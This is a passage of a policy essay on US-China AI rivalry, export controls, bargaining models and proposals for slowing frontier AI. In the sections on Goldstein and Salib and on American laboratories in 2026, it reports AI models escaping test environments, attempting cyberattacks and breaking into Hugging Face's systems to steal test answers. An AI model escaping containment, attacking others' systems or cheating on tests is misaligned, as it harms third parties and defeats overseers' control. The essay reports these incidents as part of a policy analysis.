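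Three days before the essay, China's Commerce Ministry had used harsher language in reply to three American security agencies that accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) called the accusation further evidence that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. The ministry offered constructive talks about AI on equal terms, but promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for containing Chinese AI companies. CGTN (2026) reported that a ministry spokeswoman had accused Washington in June of using national security as a pretext for the chip controls.

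In their September statements, both ministries complained of hostility, and the Commerce Ministry also complained of monopoly. Neither said that China would take more risks with AI because of the controls. The statements support the claim that exclusion causes resentment, but not that it makes development less careful.

Chinese commentators focused on Amodei's consistency. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms and technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei says a global slowdown needs China's cooperation but asks in the same essay for limits on China's chips, computing power and models. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Ma Jihua, an industry analyst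 quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" and would never really slow down themselves.

Cooperation and containment can coexist. The United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while CoCom was still withholding technology from it. Xin's objection is harder to answer. If both countries slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead, and if the chip controls also continue, the other country has no obvious way to catch up. Beijing could see a joint slowdown on these terms as an agreement to remain second. Relaxing the controls a little might not change that. Researchers at Fudan University describe Washington's selective approval of chip sales as a compromise that keeps the Chinese market open without giving China a stable supply of advanced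 computing power.

All of these statements could also be bargaining. A government that wants Washington to lift its controls gains by warning that they will ruin cooperation, whether or not it believes this. Global Times belongs to the state and chooses which experts to quote. The Commerce Ministry has argued like a party to a dispute before. In July it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that companies in both countries commonly do it, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Other Chinese statements have been more cooperative in tone. The Associated Press noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

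### Race talk in Washington

Several Western critics are more worried about what the contest does to the leading country. Arbel and Tokson point out that President Trump, soon after taking office, cancelled President Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies. Six months later the White House published its action plan, titled "Winning the Race". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson also think such talk can be self-fulfilling, by setting off a security dilemma between the two countries.

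The article in Transformer draws on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues about how American technology companies use the idea of a race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Lobbyists use whatever argument they expect to work, so these campaigns show that companies expected the China argument to be effective against safety rules, but not how many votes it changed.

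However, talk of an AI race with China doesn't depend on export controls. Transformer also describes how Nvidia and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used the same race to argue for selling more American technology abroad. Even if Washington dropped the controls, companies could keep citing competition with China to oppose regulation.

Responding to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was already leading China and gave that as a reason to carry on, because "whoever wins AI, wins", the Associated Press reported. His response counts against an argument that advocates of a lead might make, that politicians fear regulation because China is close and a wider gap would remove that excuse.

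Arbel and Tokson also doubt that hurrying secures a lead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A leader that speeds up therefore speeds up its followers too. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they rest on factories and practical skill that are hard to copy. Chip controls act on that more durable part of the lead, but they do much less to stop a rival from learning which research ideas succeed.

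### Whether China is racing

Many of the critics who expect exclusion to make China race also deny that China is racing now. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer cites Chinese policy documents in support of this view. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most mental tasks). In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under state control, as a serious national programme would need to do.

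If this picture is right, more than three years of chip controls had not produced the race that the critics predict, which weakens any claim that denial alone makes a state reckless.

The critics can answer that denial provokes a race only once the excluded government believes that superintelligence is possible and would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman make the same assumption, since a state that does not understand the stakes has no motive to race. On this view, Beijing has so far seen the controls as an economic harm, and would respond much more strongly if it came to see them as a threat to its survival. Rendall and colleagues fear that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the American story that AI will decide who dominates the world takes hold. Advocates of a lead help to spread that story when they publish essays repeating it.

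*Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Chinese leaders deliberate behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot easily tell what they believe. In September they agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence, which suggests that they now take the idea more seriously than they did in their earlier plans. If so, China's restraint in the first years of the controls is a poor guide to what it will do next. A decision to pool the country's AI chips in a single national project would be the clearest sign that China had started to race.

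## The case for trading the lead for an agreement

Some writers want the United States to lead in AI but be ready to give up part of that lead. They accept that a close race is dangerous and that China will resist exclusion, so they think Washington should offer to relax its pressure on China in return for limits that bind both countries. In their view, an advantage in chips is useful only to a country willing to trade some of it away. A coalition that intends to keep China behind no matter what China does has little to offer in return for Chinese restraint.

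### Pacing under the threat of throttling

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have argued for cooperation with China since early 2025. After DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1, many Americans called for a greater effort to win the race, but Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational response to China's progress was to collaborate.

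Goldstein and Salib's October 2026 proposal adds the threat of "throttling", which they want Washington to use to get an agreement that binds both sides. They expect China to reject a permanent second place. By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, and several unreleased models had escaped from closed test environments inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

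An equal slowdown would not remove China's objection. Suppose American laboratories are eight months ahead and both countries agree to work at half speed. Chinese laboratories would then need 16 months to reach today's American level, and if both countries stopped completely, Chinese laboratories would never reach it. A common ceiling would treat China better. American laboratories would stop at an agreed level of capability, Chinese laboratories would continue until they reached it, and both would then wait for safety research to catch up. The United States would give up its lead in model quality within months in exchange for the agreement.

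To throttle a flow is to restrict it without shutting it off. Washington could do this to chips, to rented computing power or to trade more widely, and could adjust the restriction as China responded. A bargain built on such a threat would have several stages:

1. Washington states the limits it wants both countries to accept, and what it will restrict if China refuses.
2. Beijing compares a future under the restrictions with a future under the limits.
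3. If Beijing accepts, both countries slow down, and Washington lifts the restrictions or never imposes them. Amodei's plan, by contrast, would keep the export controls.
4. If either country breaks the limits, the other is free to respond, China by racing again and the United States by restoring the restrictions.

Existing US restrictions make the threat harder to use. Washington cannot threaten to withhold chips it has withheld for years, so it would have to threaten something further or offer to lift an existing control. China may not want the chips enough for either approach to work. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) reported that export controls did not come up when Trump and Xi met in May, and that China had been restricting imports of American chips to promote its own. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the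 best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese orders were few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A wider restriction on trade would hurt China more, but it would also hurt the United States more, and China can retaliate. A threat to hurt China is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the United States almost as much. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that Beijing now depends less on the American market and has withheld critical minerals and magnets to pressure Washington.

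US policy may not suit the plan either. Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to technology controls and robust enforcement, and thinks a middle path is more likely. Controls under a middle path could be strict enough to anger Beijing without any stated conditions for lifting them.

### A bargain in which the leader shares technology

A leader can also offer a technology-sharing bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up a dangerous line of work and receives other discoveries in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty rests on a similar exchange of civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build weapons. In AI, the follower might stop trying to build self-improving systems in return for new medicines and materials that the leader's AI had found.

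No court could enforce such a bargain between great powers, so each side must prefer keeping it to breaking it. A simple model shows when that is possible. Let the first state to complete the dangerous technology win a prize worth 100, and let q be the follower's chance of winning if both race. A larger gap means a smaller q, and q never exceeds one half. Racing also causes accidents, which lower each side's payoff by 10 on average. Under the bargain, the leader finishes the work alone, without haste or accidents, and shares technology worth 30 to the follower. Sharing it lowers the leader's payoff by 15.

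If they race, the follower can expect 100q − 10 and the leader 100(1 − q) − 10. If they keep the bargain, the follower gets 30 and the leader gets 100 − 15, or 85. The follower therefore prefers the bargain when q is at most 40%, and the leader prefers it when q is at least 5%. Above 40%, the follower's chance of winning is worth more to it than the gift, and below 5%, the leader is so likely to win that it has no reason to give anything up.

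The size of the prize changes these limits:

| Value of the prize | Follower accepts if its chance of winning is | Leader offers if that chance is |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | anything up to 50% | at least about 8% |
| 100 | at most 40% | at least 5% |
| 200 | at most 20% | at least 2.5% |

If the prize is small, the two sides can strike the bargain unless the gap is very large, but if the prize is large, they can do so only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. Fear of domination has the same effect as a larger prize. If the prize is 100 and the follower would also lose 100 by coming second, it accepts the bargain only when its chance of winning is at most 20%.

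The bargain lasts because the follower can resume racing. Suppose that q is 20% and the leader, having got what it wanted, considers keeping its discoveries to itself. It would save 15, but the follower would start racing again and the leader's expected result would fall from 85 to 70, so the leader goes on sharing. If q were only 3%, the leader could expect 87 from a race and would do better to stop sharing.

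A state that gives up a line of research falls further behind in it. Its chance of winning might be 20% when it signs and 3% a few years later, and the leader could then stop sharing without much risk. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the leader cannot credibly promise to keep an agreement that it will later be strong enough to break. A follower that foresees this will refuse to sign. The leader could reassure the follower by sharing in regular instalments and letting it keep its chips, laboratories and trained researchers, so that it could return to the race at any time.

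A maintained gap works against all this. The better the chip controls work, the smaller China's chance of winning, and the less reason Washington has to share anything. Some pressure could still help. If China's chance is 45%, racing is worth 35 to it, and it will refuse an offer of 30. A believable threat to cut that chance to 25% reduces the value of racing to 15, which makes the offer attractive. But if Washington cuts the chance to 25% regardless and shares nothing, China gains nothing by giving up the work and will race for the 15.

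The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. The model also gives some reason to doubt Goldstein and Salib's premise. If both countries slow down equally, each avoids the accidents and keeps its chance of winning, so a follower that cares only about those two things would gain by agreeing. China would refuse only if it thought the slowdown would worsen its position, for example by giving the controls more time to work, or if it thought the danger of accidents was exaggerated.

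AI also fits the model less well than nuclear technology does. A state can run power stations without building warheads, and inspectors can tell the two activities apart fairly well. But the same chips and many of the same AI models serve both medical research and the development of more powerful AI. A follower that gave up the dangerous work would therefore still have much of what that work requires.

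### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Washington and Beijing have resumed talks about AI risks, though neither has traded anything for the other's restraint. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), the two countries had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them. American officials hoped for a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, and for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. After delays, the two sides instead fitted AI into a meeting between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng about trade and other matters.

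The September summit produced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House said both governments would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) nevertheless called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence and said the next round would be in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications, and that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

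The incident channel resembles a Cold War hotline, but its rules are vague. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress had urged the governments to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, which would have partly filled this gap.

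On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue's purpose was for the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nuclear powers have sometimes shared safety technology with rivals for similar reasons. Exchanging test methods would give China something useful without giving it chips, but Bessent did not ask China to give up any line of work in return.

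Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which extends the 2024 declaration beyond nuclear weapons. Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations that held the technology back.

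It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and the leaders did discuss superintelligence there. But AsiaOne's report on Bessent's summary of the trip mentions no separate session between officials. Presidents can settle a principle in conversation, but a meeting of experts is a better place to agree on which incidents to report.

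Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its chip restrictions again, including those on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement and that American laboratories should keep their lead. The 2026 talks are weak evidence for trading the lead for an agreement, because neither country has had to give up any capability.

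### Whether sharing would feed the rival

Many American politicians would object that any concession helps a competitor. Qi cites a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. In September, Trump agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The objection is most serious for chips. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing on chip controls, a speaker said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make a chip as good for another two years. A government that sold China such chips in return for a promise could not take them back if China broke it. China could use them to train any kind of model, including the kind it had promised not to build.

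Supporters of a bargain could reply that the leader can choose what to share. Sharing a new drug or a method for testing models adds little to a rival's ability to build more powerful AI. Washington could also rent Chinese companies computing power that it can cut off, instead of letting them buy the hardware. But China would then depend on American goodwill, a dependence it has been trying to end by making its own chips. The follower may therefore put the least value on the kinds of sharing that are safest for the leader.

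Another reply is that the lead will lose its value in negotiations if Washington waits too long. China's own chips are improving, and Bessent's remark about H200 orders suggests that American chips are already less attractive than their quality would imply. But Bessent also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which, if true, would give Washington more time to bargain but also less reason to do so.

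### Verification

Each government would need to know whether the other was keeping its promise. In the sharing model, suppose the follower's chance of winning is 20% and it takes the shared technology while continuing the forbidden work in secret. If the leader doesn't notice, the follower can expect 30 + 20 − 10, or 40, compared with 30 if it keeps its promise. If the leader finds out, the sharing ends and the follower gets an open race worth 10. Cheating therefore has a lower expected value than keeping the promise if the chance of discovery is above one in three.

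That requirement is modest, but it rises quickly as the gap narrows. If the follower has a 35% chance of winning, inspectors must be about 83% likely to catch it. Even these figures understate the requirement, because a leader that has slowed down is easier to overtake than one at full speed. A moderate lead therefore also lets the leader accept an agreement that it can only partly check.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, sets out why a slowdown by one country alone would not work and surveys the available methods of verification. Some of these a country can use by itself, while others need the rival's cooperation. The discussion ends with a scenario in which governments combine these tools after a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to alarm them. An incident of that kind might make both governments accept inspections that they would refuse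 today.

The escapes that Goldstein and Salib describe involved unreleased models inside companies, where a foreign inspector has the least access. China and the United States would each need to see into the other's laboratories, and both would worry that inspectors might steal what they saw. An agreement to limit the number of chips in use would be easier to check than one about what models can do, but the number of chips is a poorer measure of how dangerous the models are.

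### Whether threats would harden Beijing

Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. A threat to restrict trade unless China slows its AI would seem to confirm that warning.

The history of arms control does not necessarily reassure Beijing either, because an agreement can prevent a war and still leave one side to lose the wider contest. Mark Beall's column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (QOSHE, 2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing in which he remarked that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

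Thorbecke, writing a month before Goldstein and Salib's proposal, wanted to keep AI safety talks separate from the economic dispute because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". The talks should aim only to show each side what the other fears and how it manages the danger, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. This would avoid the resentment that threats cause. It would also require little of either government, which is perhaps why it would not get either to slow down. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) found both leaders uninterested in a slowdown and possibly hostile to one.

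The September agreement gives Thorbecke's view little support on one point. Bessent worked on the incident channel during the same weekend of meetings as trade, and combining the two did not prevent a result. But the channel required very little of China. China would find it much harder to accept a demand to limit its most advanced AI, backed by a threat to its trade, without appearing to give way.

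Washington could make acceptance easier by delivering the threat privately, applying the same limits to its own companies, and stating in advance when the restrictions would end. Timing would also matter. The two countries' trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December. If Washington threatened new trade restrictions before then, Beijing might well treat AI safety as one more demand in the trade negotiations.

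## Whether a leader uses its margin for safety

A lead gives a country time, and its government and companies decide how to use it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this decision, in which the leader's precautions depend on how far ahead it is and how much the follower minds losing.

### Gap and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c at building AI and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

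A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its hurried AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

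s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If chip controls widen the gap to 0.4 and change nothing else, safety rises to 0.8. But if the controls also make the excluded state more afraid of losing, and its enmity rises to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. Denial makes the leader safer only if it widens the gap by a larger percentage than it raises enmity, which in this example means enmity must stay below about 0.67.

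Advocates of a lead mostly discuss the gap, while their critics mostly discuss enmity. The condition includes the follower's enmity but not the leader's, so it depends on how badly the excluded state expects to fare if it loses. If that state believed an offer to share AI's benefits, its enmity would fall and the leader could be more careful at the same gap.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but the same reasoning applies. The follower has already dropped all its precautions at an enmity of 1, so more enmity cannot make it any faster, and the leader's safety level still equals the gap.

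Armstrong and colleagues' other main result is that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is about 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if it also knows its rival's. A leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to hurry. But the teams in this model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

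### What the model leaves out

The example assumes a link between denial and enmity, but Armstrong and colleagues treat the gap and enmity as unrelated. There is also no obvious way to measure a real government's enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. We can use the formula to work out the direction of each change's effect, but not to determine whether current chip controls have made American companies more or less careful.

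The model ends the race when the first team finishes, so it ignores any harm the loser causes, which is a large omission here. The leader stops at a safety level of 0.6 only because the follower is working at 0.3, just short of overtaking. After denial in the example, the follower is working at 0.1. If it went on to finish its own AI at that level, that AI would be far more dangerous than the winner's.

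The model also treats each side as a single team, while the United States has several leading companies. Suppose the best American company is 0.4 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 0.8, and only 0.05 ahead of an American rival with an enmity of 0.2. With only the Chinese rival, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.5. The American rival limits the leader to 0.25, even though that rival minds losing much less. If Washington doubles the gap with China, the leader's safety level stays at 0.25.

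Real competition in AI may have no finish line either. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) considered a race in which companies try to stay ahead indefinitely, and wrote that the further the front-runner is ahead of the second-place company, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. This supports the case for a lead, but only over whichever company is second. If that company is American, holding China back does not widen that lead.

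### Commercial rivals in the 2026 models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), tries to quantify this problem by modeling three equal companies in one country during a "takeoff period". The period starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. The risk of catastrophe rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at one company destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, a company that arrives early has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

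Each company therefore weighs a month of delay against the danger the month would remove. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is about 1.39 for a full-speed race and corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by about 0.083. Companies under a common rule would accept a reduction of 0.0025, which makes up for the wait itself. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for the prize. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only its own third of the danger it adds.

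| | Share of compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

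This model has no foreign rival, and the companies still race. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39% if each company already has to count all the danger its own research adds. Gan averages the two figures to get 65%. The average falls to 44% if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan's model is weak evidence that commercial competition is why real laboratories move so fast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, and then made the prize attractive enough that they would do so. The model shows that commercial competition could be enough to cause a race, but not that it is the cause of this one.

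Gan compares equal companies, but the same prize formula gives a rough idea of how a lead affects a company's incentive to hurry. When all three companies are level, arriving a month earlier improves a company's odds enough to raise the value of its stake by about 2.5%. For a company a year ahead of two level rivals, the gain from another month is still about 2.1%, and at two years it is about 1.3%. So even a year's lead over its competitors reduces a company's commercial reason to hurry by only about a sixth, and a year's lead over China does not reduce it at all.

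The model also suggests that companies could end the race by all publishing their research findings at once. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But as Gan notes, those findings would reach foreign competitors too. To end the race among its own companies while maintaining a gap with China, a coalition would need them to share their most valuable research with one another and keep it from Chinese spies.

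Gan describes two other models from 2026. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms face the same risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. They can keep racing for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A leader's estimate of the danger may therefore matter as much as the size of its lead. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors find that when an industry with fixed resources splits into more firms, more of those resources go into speed. This agrees with Gan's baseline result, in which the race gets faster as the number of companies rises from two to four.

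### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence team following the Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined out of fear of a German weapon, left at the end of the year, but almost everyone else stayed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany's surrender. They tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

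By 1944 the project had its own momentum. The war with Japan also gave its leaders a separate reason to hurry, so they were not simply wasting a safety margin. But the case shows that a programme that starts as a race can keep its speed after the rival has gone.

The period after the war is a cleaner test, because the United States had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949. Los Alamos went on doing dangerous experiments by hand. In August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a shell around the same core when it slipped, and he died too. The laboratory switched from manual work to remote control only after this second accident,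 although it had had time to do so earlier.

The missile gap is a different kind of evidence because the US government learned it was ahead after fearing it was behind. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was winning in missiles. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach America, and in September 1961 US intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, told the public that American forces were superior. The United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles.

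Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, explained in 1967 that the government had planned for what the Soviet Union might build, not what it had. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. The Air Force and the Navy were also competing with each other, since each had a missile programme to defend. McNamara did refuse Air Force requests for many more missiles, so the lead may have moderated the build-up somewhat, though it did not stop it.

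During the same build-up, in June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces, so that nobody could fire them without authorization. The locks did not reduce the American lead. A leader may well take precautions that don't slow it down and still refuse those that would shrink its lead. The same distinction matters for evidence about AI companies, because a company that adds a safety team may still refuse to slow its training schedule.

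### American laboratories in 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment among the signatories.

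In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make a slowdown possible later. They did not ask any company to slow down. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

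OpenAI then slowed down twice. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in late September. Its security upgrades after the first attack had proved insufficient, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

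Anthropic also gave up some speed after its own models escaped test environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

These pauses are the best evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up time for safety. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and there is little reason to doubt it. But each company acted after its models had attacked or entered someone else's systems, much as Los Alamos changed its methods after Slotin's death. None of the reports mentions the lead over China as a reason. The lead may have made the pauses easier, but we cannot know whether OpenAI would have stopped if a Chinese laboratory had been a few weeks behind it.

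A pause by one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. In Gan's model, if one of three companies permanently cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A pause of a few weeks would achieve much less.

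In a letter published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). The agreement that followed later that month came from the White House and did not include any pacing measures.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It is a one-page voluntary agreement, which Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

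- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to make sure that this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, though Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law. It sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish audit results, and does not limit how fast they may develop AI. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

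Gan's model gives a reason to expect modest results from an agreement of this kind. Suppose every company responds to the audits by raising the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls substantially, from 75% to about 54%. But safer development also lets each company hurry more, and the share spent on capability research rises from 50% to 75%. With the same spending on safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The model cannot measure how well audits work in practice, and good audits might prevent accidents that it does not describe.

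The accord is the leading country's main collective response to a summer of AI accidents. It resembles Kennedy's locks more than a slowdown, because the companies accepted additional checks but remained free to move as fast as they liked. Basu reports that OpenAI launched a range of more independent and persistent AI products on the day the companies signed it.

### Proposals for an agreed ceiling

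In November OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, proposed something closer to pacing. They wrote that AI companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two men wanted shared rules so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

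Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training, and reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Such a measure is appealing because a laboratory can calculate it before turning a model into a product.

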